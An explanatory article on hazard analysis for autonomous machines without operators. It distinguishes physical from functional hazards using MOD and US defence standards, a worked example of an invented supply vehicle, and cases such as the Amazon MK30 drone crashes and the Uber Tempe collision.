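# Physical and functional hazards in autonomous systems without a human operator

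## Hazards, controls and machines that run without an operator

Some road vehicles, drones, trains, mine trucks and ships run with nobody at the controls. Safety engineers analyse them much as they analyse crewed machines. They list the situations in which the machine could hurt someone, estimate how bad and how likely the harm is, and add measures that reduce it. They sort these situations into physical and functional hazards. A physical hazard, such as a cable with damaged insulation, comes from a system's materials, stored energy, surfaces or surroundings. A functional hazard comes from what the system does, does wrongly or fails to do, as when a brake does not respond to a command.

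Removing the operator seems to affect physical and functional hazards differently. (An operator here is a person who watches the machine continuously, on board or remotely, and can take over in time to prevent harm.) In a report for Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) argued that with an uncrewed machine, some physical hazards have fewer chances to arise, but engineers have fewer ways to control functional hazards.

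### From hazard to accident

An invented example, an uncrewed electric supply vehicle that carries equipment between two sites over roads and grass, helps with the definitions. The vehicle has a mass of 2,000 kg, a 60 kWh battery and a top speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), and it brakes at 5 m/s². It detects obstacles in camera images with a neural network, a program that learned its task from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nobody rides in the vehicle or watches it continuously.

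At top speed, the vehicle has a kinetic energy of ½ × 2,000 × 10² = 100,000 joules. Once the brakes act, it stops in 2 seconds and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. Every second of delay before braking adds another 10 metres. The full battery stores 216 million joules, roughly 2,000 times the energy of the moving vehicle, and still holds that energy when the vehicle is parked.

The definitions come mostly from the White Book, the UK Ministry of Defence's introduction to system safety (MOD, 2018). A hazard is a situation with the potential to cause harm, such as the supply vehicle driving towards a person it has not detected, or an exposed high-voltage terminal. A cause is whatever brings about the hazard. Causes include mechanical failures, software errors and outside factors such as weather or the loss of a communications network, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. An accident is an event,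 or a sequence of events, in which unintended harm occurs. If the hazard occurs and harm could have followed but did not, the MOD calls this an incident.

The White Book arranges these terms in an accident sequence with three steps: an initiating event, a hazardous state and an accident. For the supply vehicle it might go like this:

- **Initiating event:** low sun washes out the camera image, and the neural network misses a person on the track.
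- **Hazardous state:** the vehicle keeps driving towards that person at 10 m/s.
- **Accident:** the vehicle hits the person.

Breaking the sequence at any point prevents the accident. A sunshade might stop the hazardous state from arising, and a person who jumps clear stops it from causing an injury. Not every sequence needs the first step. MOD notes that physical hazards are often already present in a system, whereas functional hazards usually need an initiating event such as a failure or an operator's error. The charged battery, for example, is a hazard even when the vehicle is parked in its shed with every component working.

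Risk combines severity, which is how bad the harm would be, with likelihood, which is how probable it is. Risk applies to accidents, not hazards, and MOD warns that people often wrongly assign a single risk to a hazard. An undetected person in front of the vehicle is one hazard, but it can lead to a bruise at 1 m/s or a death at 10 m/s, and either outcome is far more likely in a busy depot than on an empty track at night.

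The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard that grades hazards by severity and likelihood. Severity has four levels, from "catastrophic", which covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more, to "negligible", which covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix then converts each pair of levels into a high, serious, medium or low risk. A possible death rates as serious if it is unlikely but conceivable in the life of the machine, and as medium if it is improbable, so a vehicle that can kill someone cannot rate below medium while the hazard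 exists.

Institutions also differ on what counts as harm. The White Book's definition of a hazard covers harm to people, while the MOD's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which the ministry writes into contracts, also counts situations that could damage equipment or the environment. The wider definition matters for uncrewed machines. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that safety analysts may have to treat damage to equipment as an accident outcome even when no operator is there to get hurt.

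### The order of preference among controls

A control is a measure that reduces risk. Design controls are built into the machine, while operational controls concern how, where and by whom people use it. Engineers do not treat all controls as equally good. In MIL-STD-882E the Department of Defense ranks them in decreasing order of effectiveness, and tells engineers to move down the list only when the better options are infeasible or insufficient. Applied to the hazard of the supply vehicle striking a person, the order looks like this:

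1. **Eliminate the hazard** by choosing a different design or material. An enclosed conveyor between the two sites would do it, but then there would be no vehicle.
2. **Alter the design** to lower the severity or the likelihood of an accident. Halving the top speed to 5 m/s cuts both the kinetic energy and the braking distance to a quarter, 25,000 joules and 2.5 metres.
3. **Add safety features** that interrupt the accident sequence, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper that applies the brakes whatever the neural network has detected.
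4. **Add warnings**, for example a horn and a flashing light.
5. **Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment**: marked crossing points, a rule that staff keep off the track while the vehicle moves, high-visibility jackets.

The Department of Defense advises against using the last group as the only protection where an accident could be catastrophic or critical (the next severity level down, which includes permanent partial disability). It also rules out classifying a hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of any amount of training, warnings or protective equipment. This makes sense because a horn or a rule works only if somebody notices it and reacts correctly every time, while a lower top speed doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

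This ranking is still current. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, lists a September 2023 reissue of MIL-STD-882E with minor changes, and the U.S. Air Force told its engineers to apply the same order of precedence in a May 2026 supplement. The British MOD requires contractors to follow a similar order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, protective equipment and, last, monitoring for preventative or corrective action.

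An operator who watches a machine and brakes when something looks wrong would rank low on either list, because that protection depends on training, procedure and attention. But a human driver also does a great deal that no designer ever wrote down as a control, so removing the operator takes away more than the kind of control that safety engineers trust least.

### How an autonomous machine works

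*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. Such systems are not new. London's Docklands Light Railway, one of the paper's examples, has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic. Newer systems, such as self-driving cars, work in surroundings that change quickly and that they can only partly observe. Their goals are also incomplete. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in the details along the way, but an autonomous vehicle has to make those decisions without a human's understanding of the world.

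McDermid and colleagues describe the machine's operation as a repeating cycle of four steps:

1. **Sense.** Instruments measure properties of the environment. A barometer, for instance, measures air pressure.
2. **Understand.** Software derives more abstract properties from the measurements, as when it calculates altitude from air pressure with corrections for the weather. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, the machine's picture of its situation.
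3. **Decide.** Software chooses a course of action that serves the machine's purpose.
4. **Act.** The machine moves, signals or handles an object. This changes the environment or the machine itself, and the next round of sensing picks up the change.

The supply vehicle senses its surroundings and motion with cameras and wheel sensors. The neural network turns images into a list of obstacles, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and the motors and brakes carry out the plan. An error early in this cycle affects the steps that follow. If the network leaves a person off the list, a planner with no faults can still steer the vehicle into that person.

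Developers usually use machine learning in the understanding and deciding steps, alone or alongside conventional software, largely because they cannot fully specify the tasks involved. For example, no one has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so developers train a network on many labelled examples instead. This is a problem for safety work, which normally involves tracing each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. The MOD accepts that such tracing might not be possible through a machine-learning component, and asks contractors for alternative arguments in those cases.

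### Who is still nearby

Uncrewed vehicles still have people around them. Technicians repair, charge and update the supply vehicle, and other staff load and unload it. Pedestrians and other drivers share its route. Rescuers may have to approach it after a crash, when the battery could be damaged and the motors could still have power. A driverless train or taxi also carries passengers, who are exposed for the whole journey but usually cannot steer or brake. Remote staff may answer the vehicle's requests for help from a control room, where a battery fire in the vehicle cannot reach them. They count as operators only if they watch continuously and can step in before harm occurs.

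This mix of people complicates risk assessment. In defence work, analysts commonly judge harm to "involved" people, such as users, separately from harm to the general public. In their report, Bloomfield and colleagues note that without direct operators it may be unclear who counts as involved. A technician with the battery case open seems clearly involved, but a warehouse worker who crosses the vehicle's path twice a day and has had no training on it is harder to classify. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary explicitly, agreeing it with the people accountable for the risk, and limiting contact with the machine where possible.

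### The 2021 argument, step by step

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for engineers who have to justify the safety of autonomous systems with machine-learning components. They had two uses in mind, a surveillance drone and a transport vehicle that carries equipment over reasonably well-managed terrain, much like the supply vehicle. Their remarks on physical and functional hazards take up one short paragraph, and their practical point is that checklists and experience from earlier systems may need adapting. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

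1. Without an operator, a machine has less continuous contact with people, so some physical hazards may arise in fewer situations.
2. Functional hazards will probably leave less room for operational controls.
3. An autonomous system's behaviour is interactive and possibly non-deterministic (roughly, the same situation may not always produce the same behaviour), and this makes it hard to assess.

Therefore functional risk is harder to reduce in a machine without an operator.

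The original wording is cautious. The number of situations in which some physical hazards can occur "may be smaller", and functional hazards "will likely have less potential" for operational controls. The paragraph contains no accident data and rests on engineering judgement. That is reasonable in a guide for analysts, but it means each premise could hold for one kind of machine but not another.

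The main support for the conclusion is the loss of operational controls, which Bloomfield and colleagues directly connect to the difficulty of reducing risk. They consider remote monitoring as a substitute but expect that it would need trained people and might not work in all situations. The difficulty of assessing behaviour supports the conclusion less directly. An engineer who cannot estimate how often the supply vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian also cannot show that a new control has made such failures rarer, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is now low enough. The claim about physical hazards only provides a contrast, and someone could reject it and still accept the rest of the argument.

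Uncrewed machines may still be safer overall, since keeping a driver out of danger could outweigh a somewhat higher functional risk. Removing the driver reduces the number of hazardous situations, but not necessarily their severity. If the supply vehicle's battery catches fire on the road, there is no driver in the cab to be burned, but a technician who opens the battery case in the workshop still faces the same 216 million joules. On the functional side, a driver who saw the vehicle heading for a pedestrian could have braked. Without a driver, the vehicle must detect its own mistake, or someone must have kept the pedestrian off the track. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers have long known how to analyse failures such as the loss of propulsion or communications, but that these may pose new problems when no humans are present to manage them.

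## What separates a physical hazard from a functional one

Bloomfield and colleagues claim one thing about physical hazards and something else about functional hazards, so their argument needs a dividing line that engineers can apply to a real machine. The White Book's contrast between what a system is and what it does is a starting point. The MOD's physical examples include noise, dangerous materials, sharp edges, hot surfaces, electrocution and fire. Functional problems come from failure, malfunction or poor performance, and how much they matter depends on the job the system is supposed to do. The two also tend to differ in other ways:

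| | Physical hazard | Functional hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes from** | What the system is | What the system does or fails to do |
| **Exists** | Often from the start | Usually only after an initiating event |
| **How engineers find it** | Usually by examining the machine and its surroundings | By investigating possible malfunctions in depth |
| **Role of rules** | Prescriptive health and safety law often covers it | Following the rules is not enough to assure safety |

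The row on finding hazards probably matters most in daily work. Someone inspecting the parked supply vehicle can spot a frayed cable or a sharp bracket, but can't see that its neural network fails to detect people when the sun is low.

*OSB Number* (2025), a safety notice from the drone manufacturer Skydio, describes a real fault of this hidden kind. The flight control system of Skydio's X10 drone may stop responding in roughly 1 in 55,600 flights, after which the motors lose power and the drone crashes. A parked X10 shows no sign of the fault, and a tester who flew it 1,000 times would have about a 98% chance of never seeing the fault. Eleven months after the notice, Skydio had released software that it expected to make in-flight disruptions rarer but was still looking for the root cause.

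Engineers therefore cause failures on purpose. In tests of its MK30 delivery drone, Amazon uses software to stop a motor, a speed controller or a propeller, and checks that the drone can stay in the air, fly back and land on a pad reserved for such cases. Another test disables the main flight computer. The company builds a test for every hazard on a long list, but it has no tests for hazards that nobody thought of.

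Rules work better for physical hazards than for functional ones because they can set limits that an inspector can measure, such as the highest safe temperature of a surface that people touch. A similar rule for the supply vehicle's obstacle detection would have to cover every kind of person, posture and lighting. Experience with earlier systems is also more useful for physical hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues describe hazards such as fire as generic, whereas functional hazards can be specific to one system or even one mission, as when a machine misclassifies a waypoint. A fire checklist from an older vehicle would probably need only small changes for the supply vehicle, but a list of the older vehicle's functional hazards might miss most of the supply vehicle's.

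The MOD hedges several of these contrasts with "usually" or "often", and there are exceptions. Some physical hazards also need an event to start them, as when cable insulation that was sound at delivery wears through. The event that initiates a functional hazard need not be a failure or an operator's error. For example, the supply vehicle's network may have been bad at detecting people in low sun since it was trained, in which case an ordinary sunset is enough to create the hazardous state.

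### How software causes harm

The MOD uses software as its example of something with functional safety problems but no physical ones. Software cannot directly electrocute, burn or deafen anyone, because it has no voltage, temperature or volume of its own. It causes harm through the equipment it controls. If a mistake in the supply vehicle's planner sets the speed to 10 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the vehicle has 100,000 joules of kinetic energy rather than 1,000.

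Software can also cause harm through people who rely on its information. The MOD's examples of hazards include a loss of radar coverage for air traffic control and corrupted data in the systems that distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. These failures can kill people only through how a controller or gunner responds.

So nobody can call a piece of software safe without knowing how it will be used. The MOD says that any item whose function changes may be "safe" in one application and "unsafe" in another. An image-recognition program that misses one object in a thousand would make a warehouse's stock list slightly wrong when used to count parcels, but in the supply vehicle the same program, with the same error rate, could miss a person.

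When a system is used can matter as much as what it is used for. Skydio's *X10D Enabling Blackout Mode In Flight May Cause Emergency Landing or Crash* (2026) describes a setting that could briefly interrupt the drone's onboard processing. The drone might then wrongly register a critical system as unavailable and land without a command or lose control. On the ground, the same interruption could not make the drone fall. Skydio fixed the fault within two weeks of the notice.

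### The same hazard with two kinds of protection

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), in a short guide to its general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its example is an electric motor that could overheat. Engineers can give the motor special insulation that withstands high temperatures, or use a temperature sensor in the windings to cut the power before the motor gets too hot. Both measures can protect against the same hazard, but only the cut-out counts as functional safety, because it has to detect the rising temperature and respond correctly, while the insulation works without responding to anything.

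The IEC classifies protective measures here, whereas the MOD and Bloomfield and colleagues classify hazards. The two schemes are compatible if the engineer tracks any hazards that each measure adds. For example, a hot motor is a physical hazard. A cut-out reduces the risk, but people then depend on it, so its failure to act is a functional hazard that a motor with better insulation wouldn't have. This matters for uncrewed machines because engineers may replace a watching human with sensors and software.

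A second example in the guide, a rotating blade under a hinged cover, shows some of the work this creates. The cover protects people by being solid while it is shut, but someone lifts it regularly to clean the blade. When it rises by 5 mm or more, an interlock must cut power to the motor and apply a brake that stops the blade within one second. Engineers must also decide how reliable this response has to be, based on how badly the blade could injure someone, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often people lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. The IEC assigns the interlock level 2 on a scale of four "safety integrity levels", where level 4 is the most demanding. The requirement applies to the whole chain, including the switch, circuit, motor and brake.

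ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, separates hazards by their cause. It covers hazards that result when safety-related electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It leaves out fire, smoke, heat, electric shock, radiation, toxicity and similar hazards, unless a malfunction of one of those systems directly causes them. If a rock pierces the battery of an electric car and starts a fire, the fire is out of scope. If a faulty electronic controller overcharges the same battery and starts a fire, it is in scope, though the flames are just as hot. (A network that misses a pedestrian when nothing has broken is out of scope too, since that is an insufficiency and not a malfunction.)

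This rule determines which engineering process applies. Someone still has to prevent an excluded fire under other rules. To classify a fire hazard, an engineer has to know how the fire would start.

### Does the hazard remain when the machine is off?

A quick test classifies a hazard as physical if it would remain with the machine switched off, and as functional if it would disappear. The test works well in easy cases. The supply vehicle's sharp bracket and charged battery are still hazards when the vehicle is off, but there is no longer a danger that it will drive into a person it hasn't detected.

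The distinction also applies to cold weather, which Bloomfield and colleagues use as an example of overlap between the two categories. On a very cold morning, a bare metal handle on the supply vehicle can injure a technician's skin whether the vehicle is on or off, which makes it a physical hazard. The same cold may slow the vehicle's computer. If braking starts half a second late as a result, the vehicle travels another 5 metres at top speed. This hazard is functional because it exists only while the vehicle is driving. An engineer should record both hazards, even though they have the same cause.

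The test would wrongly classify noise and moving parts as functional, because both hazards disappear when the motors stop. The MOD lists noise as a physical hazard, and a drone's propellers can cut a hand even when everything works as intended.

When a battery's management software fails, the result of the test can depend on when it is applied. This software monitors the cells and stops charging when they are full. If charging continues, the cells can overheat, and a damaged cell may catch fire hours later, when the vehicle is off. Someone who applies the test just before the fire would call the hazard physical, even though its cause was functional. Under ISO 26262, the fire would be in scope if the malfunction directly caused it.

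The test works worst for a vehicle that stops in a live traffic lane. Suppose the supply vehicle shuts down while crossing a public road. Switching it off changes nothing because it is already off, so the test indicates a physical hazard. But the problem is that the vehicle has failed to clear the road. The stopped vehicle has no kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car approaching at 25 m/s (90 km/h) has about 470,000 joules, nearly five times what the supply vehicle has at top speed.

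A vehicle can create a similar danger before it stops. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated hard braking by Zoox's driverless vehicles and found that they had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and three caused injuries. In March 2025 Zoox filed a recall because its software could make the vehicles brake unnecessarily hard.

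A different test classifies all these cases correctly. A hazard is physical if it would still be there when the machine did exactly what it should, and functional otherwise. The cold handle, the noise and the spinning propellers are therefore physical hazards, while the late braking, the overcharged battery and the blocked lane are functional ones.

Telling a physical hazard from a functional one requires knowing what the machine should do. Suppose a person steps out 5 metres in front of the supply vehicle at top speed. The vehicle needs 10 metres to stop even with perfect braking, so the hazard seems to be physical, a heavy object in motion. But perhaps the vehicle should have been driving more slowly in a place where people step out, in which case the hazard is functional. For the blade under its cover, the figures of 5 mm and one second are enough to decide. Nobody has a complete specification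 of good driving, so engineers can disagree about such cases without either having made a mistake. The switch-off test is a reasonable first check, except when the danger is that the machine fails to act.

It is also a poor guide for anything in the air, where switching off can be the accident itself.

### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

Amazon's MK30 is a six-propeller drone that takes off, flies and lands autonomously. On 16 December 2024, two of them crashed minutes apart while Amazon was testing a software upgrade at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg report, available in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). It draws on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, and on people familiar with the matter.

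Shortly before 10 a.m., the first MK30 drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At about 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Without air resistance, the drones would have hit the ground at about 130 and 120 km/h.

Faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut down the propellers. According to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), the NTSB told the *New York Post* that the drones wrongly determined they had touched down because of an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software. Shutting down the motors after a real landing is correct and makes the propellers safe to approach, but the same response to a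 false reading at 66 metres caused a crash.

The previous model, the MK27, had a physical check on whether it had landed. At touchdown, the ground pushed in two metal prongs on its underside called squat switches. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Three people told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes.

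Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. According to Claims Journal, the company also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that multiple sensor inputs now kept a bad lidar reading from causing an accident. Amazon would not describe how those systems work.

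The NTSB record supports only part of this account. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB entry for one of the two drones, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The probable cause doesn't mention the squat switches. The entry lists no injuries and classifies the damage as substantial, whereas Bloomberg described the first drone as destroyed.

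The accounts conflict most clearly over the weather. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The copied record describes conditions only as good enough to fly by sight, which doesn't rule out light rain. The final report is the better evidence, so rain is best treated as an unconfirmed part of the explanation. The false altitude and the software update are well supported whether or not it rained.

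The claim about the switches is plausible but unproven. Under the MK27's voting rule, as Bloomberg's source described it, two switches that the ground hadn't pushed in would have outvoted one false lidar reading, and the motors would have kept running. But that source is anonymous, and Amazon has not published the MK30's landing logic. A second lidar running the same faulty software might not have helped, since two drones failed in the same way within minutes. The switches would have been useful because they detected contact with the ground instead of relying on lidar.

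The redesign also connects the two kinds of hazard. Amazon designed the MK27 to land in customers' gardens, and enclosed its propellers to limit injuries to people and pets. The MK30 has more exposed propellers, but it stays in the air and drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres). One of Bloomberg's sources thought this change might be why the switches were removed. If so, a delivery method that kept people away from a physical hazard also led engineers to remove a check against a functional one. An inspector could easily have seen that the prongs were gone, but would have had to ask what the software does when it has the wrong altitude to see why that might matter.

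On 12 March 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a test plan for Amazon's updated drone software, which included changes to altitude sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Amazon reported making more than 5,000 test flights with its improvements, and it resumed deliveries.

### Energy and its release

The Pendleton crashes also suggest an objection to the distinction. A wrong altitude reading can injure someone only through a physical event, such as the drone falling on them. If all harm from these machines is physical in the end, functional hazards may just be causes of physical ones, and engineers could do without the separate category.

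Another objection is that no hazard belongs to a machine alone. The IEC warns that nobody can determine safety, functional or otherwise, without considering the systems as a whole and the environment they interact with. The MOD likewise counts people, procedures and organisations as parts of a system. An exposed terminal in a locked, empty room threatens no one. It becomes dangerous when a technician has a key, the procedure allows work with the power on, and someone has left the cover off. On this view, a machine's physical properties never create a hazard by themselves, and even an exposed terminal is a hazard because of the state of the whole system.

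Both objections are largely correct, but they leave room for a more modest distinction, in which physical energy determines how bad the harm can be and function determines when that energy is released. The two categories then describe different contributions to the same accident. This answers the first objection because engineers can act on either contribution, by limiting the energy or by preventing its release at the wrong time. It is also compatible with the second, since a whole system can still contain energy in one place and a faulty decision in another.

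An earlier Amazon crash fits this view. In June 2021 the motors of a test drone failed over eastern Oregon and it fell 160 feet (49 metres), according to an FAA report described by DroneXL (2022). The lithium battery caught fire and burned several acres of wheat stubble. The fall released about 480 joules per kilogram of drone, whereas a lithium battery typically stores several hundred thousand joules per kilogram. The motor failure determined when the drone came down, but the battery made a large fire possible. FLYING reports a similar sequence from October 2025, when two MK30s hit a crane in Arizona and their batteries caught fire.

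The energy view is incomplete, however, because some of the energy may come from outside the system. Most of the fuel for the 2021 fire was in the field, and the stopped supply vehicle is dangerous because of the cars that approach it. An engineer who added up only the energy on board would underestimate both hazards.

Function can affect the severity of harm as well as its timing. The supply vehicle's planner chooses its speed, and therefore its kinetic energy. A false landing signal at 1 metre would have made the MK30 hit the ground at about 4 m/s instead of 36. Energy can also be released without any function going wrong, as when someone touches a worn cable.

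Some harm can't be explained by the release of energy. A toxic leak injures people through chemistry, and the amount of energy involved is a poor predictor of how severe the harm will be. If an uncrewed vehicle fails to deliver medicine, a patient may die even though the vehicle released no energy at anyone. The functional failure alone determines the harm in that case, so functional hazards include more than the failures that trigger physical hazards.

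A system's energy and function do not determine who is in its path. The two MK30 drones at Pendleton fell on a closed test range. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a residential garage in suburban Detroit in November 2026. The FAA opened an investigation.

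## How each kind of hazard is found and analysed

The MOD wants engineers to use the same risk assessment for physical and functional hazards, but different techniques to find them. For physical hazards, engineers list what the machine contains and who could come into contact with it. For functional hazards, they list what the machine is supposed to do and work out how each task could go wrong. The list of functional hazards is usually longer and much harder to finish.

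### Listing energy and materials

Engineers often start with a checklist. The MOD's *Hazard Checklists* (2007), which newer guidance has replaced, lists 15 kinds of hazardous component, including flammable substances, pressure systems, electrical sources, rotating machinery and parts that can cut or puncture.

The engineer then has to connect each item to people. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a textbook chapter, describes an accident as an unwanted flow of energy that gets past inadequate barriers and injures people or damages property. So for every item, the engineer asks what separates it from people, who could get past that barrier, and when. For the supply vehicle, the result might look like this:

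| Source | Amount | Who could come into contact with it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of the vehicle | 100,000 J at 10 m/s | Pedestrians, other road users, loading staff | While it moves |
| Energy in the battery | 216 million J when full | Technicians, rescuers, anyone near a fire | Always |
| High-voltage cables | 400 V | Technicians, rescuers | While connected, perhaps even after a crash |
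| Hot motors and brakes | Surfaces above 60 °C | Technicians | During a drive and for a while afterwards |
| Battery chemicals | Toxic smoke, corrosive liquid | Technicians, rescuers, people downwind | After damage or overheating |
| Sharp bracket | One exposed edge | Loading staff, technicians | Always |

The columns about people matter as much as the amounts. A pedestrian is exposed to the passing vehicle for a few seconds, while a technician may spend an hour beside an open battery case. The voltage and temperature amounts are invented.

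SLAC, a US national laboratory that runs particle accelerators, uses its *Hazard Analysis Procedure* (2026) to find hazards before workers service equipment. A worker identifies every energy source and compares it with a threshold, then goes through each task, from setting up to cleaning and troubleshooting. The laboratory requires lockout above some thresholds, including 50 volts with a current of 5 milliamps or more, and a surface temperature of 60 °C. Lockout means isolating the energy source and locking it off. Technicians would therefore have to lock out the supply vehicle's cables, although the battery cells behind the switch would stay charged.

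The procedure also covers combinations of hazards, such as water near electrical equipment, or a burst of compressed air that startles someone on a ladder. Other hazards depend on where a part is placed, such as a brake hose next to a hot motor. MOD's *ASEMS Toolkit* has a separate technique for these, zonal hazard analysis, which examines the physical layout of a system.

The table is short because machines store energy in only a few forms. Most machines share these forms, so the same table can be used for different kinds of machine. The MOD's 2007 document has special checklists for ships and aircraft, but only the generic one for land systems. SLAC wrote its procedure for laboratory equipment, yet a vehicle technician could use most of it unchanged. A drone would need an extra row for the energy it has from its height above the ground.

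Engineers have to work out the amounts and the people again for each machine. If they removed the driver from an existing truck, they would cross the driver out of the third column but keep every row. This fits the claim by Bloomfield and colleagues that some physical hazards may arise in fewer situations.

SLAC sets no threshold for kinetic energy and tells workers to evaluate each situation. This is sensible, because a vehicle with 100,000 joules of kinetic energy endangers nobody on an empty track. When people are nearby, whether it hits them depends on how it steers and brakes, which a list of energy sources doesn't cover.

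### Functions, guidewords and phases

MOD's *Functional Safety Analysis* describes a method for the functional side. Engineers can start it before they have decided whether hardware, software or a person will carry out each function. The main steps are:

1. List the functions. Braking is an obvious one, but the list should also include warnings, protective functions and anything a human operator does.
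2. Apply guidewords to each function. What if it is absent, unintended, too much, too little, too early or too late?
3. Place each deviation in a phase of operation, such as driving, loading or maintenance.
4. Work out the effect and rate its severity and probability.

Guidewords come from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for flows through pipes. A team of experts asks what would happen if there were, for example, more pressure or less volume than the designers intended. As Downes and Chung explain in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, the team reasons about the consequences of each deviation but does not calculate how likely it is.

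The severity of a failure can depend on the phase of flight. The MOD's example is an aircraft that cannot slow down on the ground. If the crew discovers this on landing, the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed, which the MOD rates as "catastrophic". If the crew finds out earlier and can choose a more suitable airport, alert the emergency services and prepare the passengers, the rating falls one level to "hazardous". During taxiing, the same fault is "major" if the aircraft bumps into a terminal or a vehicle, and has no safety effect if the crew steers around every obstacle. The "hazardous" and "no safety effect" ratings both depend on the crew's actions, so applying them to an uncrewed aircraft would wrongly assume that a crew is present.

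The next table applies the method to one function of the supply vehicle, "detect an obstacle and stop". In the first three rows, a person is standing 15 metres ahead when the vehicle should begin to brake from 10 m/s. If everything works, it stops after 10 metres, 5 metres short of the person. The severity levels are those of MIL-STD-882E, where "marginal" covers injuries that cause the loss of at least one day of work.

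| Guideword | What the vehicle does | Phase | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not brake | Driving between sites | Hits the person at 10 m/s | Catastrophic |
| Too late | Brakes after one second | Driving between sites | Hits the person at about 7 m/s | Catastrophic |
| Too little | Brakes at half strength | Driving between sites | Hits the person at 5 m/s | Critical |
| Too much | Brakes so hard that its load slides off | Driving between sites | Equipment falls on someone beside the track | Marginal |
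| Unintended | Brakes for a shadow | Driving on a public road | The car behind runs into it | Critical |
| Too early | Stops 40 metres short of a parked van | Crossing a public road | Blocks the road when it could have cleared it | Critical |
| None: works as designed | Stops for a fallen branch and waits | Crossing a public road | Stands in traffic until someone moves the branch | Critical |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Another analyst might call the impact at 5 m/s catastrophic, because a person who falls under a two-tonne vehicle can die. Severity also depends on the surroundings. The MOD notes that losing a car's anti-lock braking may be more serious on a wet or icy road. Similarly, the supply vehicle would slide further on wet grass.

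The last row is easy to miss because no guideword leads to it. The MOD covers such cases with a separate prompt to consider hazards that might come from normal performance. Here the vehicle detects the branch and stops, as its designers specified. This is still a functional hazard, like a shutdown in a traffic lane, because the designers gave the vehicle no means of clearing the road. A driver would probably have reversed off the road or got out and moved the branch.

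The method can also miss physical hazards. According to the MOD, it is not good at examining hazards related to components or their location, and engineers must combine it with other techniques. An analyst could apply guidewords to every function of the supply vehicle without finding the sharp bracket.

### A missed pedestrian when nothing has broken

The "absent" row does not show why the vehicle failed to brake, and the cause determines which standard applies. If a cable to the camera has come loose, the neural network receives no image and misses the person. This is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. The network could also miss the person because of low sun, which was rare in its training data, even though the camera, cable and computer all work. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of insufficiency, as well as foreseeable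 misuse.

Both failures lead to the same collision, but they need different remedies. A second camera of the same type protects against a loose cable, but it does little about low sun if its images go to the same network, which will probably miss the person in both sets of images. To deal with low sun, engineers need different training data, another type of sensor, or a rule that keeps the vehicle off the track when the sun is low.

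In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out that methods focused on failures do not explicitly assess whether the intended functions are safe. They adapted the HAZOP guidewords to perception systems that use machine learning. Analysts use "other than" to consider wrong classifications, as when a Tesla displayed the moon as an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again.

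In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate two of their guidewords. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, which they class as "late". In the seconds before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, which they class as "intermittent". It discarded the history of her movement with each change, so it could mispredict her path even with no broken components, and at one point it predicted that she would move along a turning lane and not across the road.

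A missed pedestrian is not always a hazard. In one of the paper's images of a crossing, a detector misses people who are partly hidden by trees or by another pedestrian, but detects the person most exposed to traffic. Molloy and McDermid argue that the vehicle's behaviour might still be safe. To judge whether a detection error is hazardous, an analyst therefore needs to know where the people are and what the vehicle will do next.

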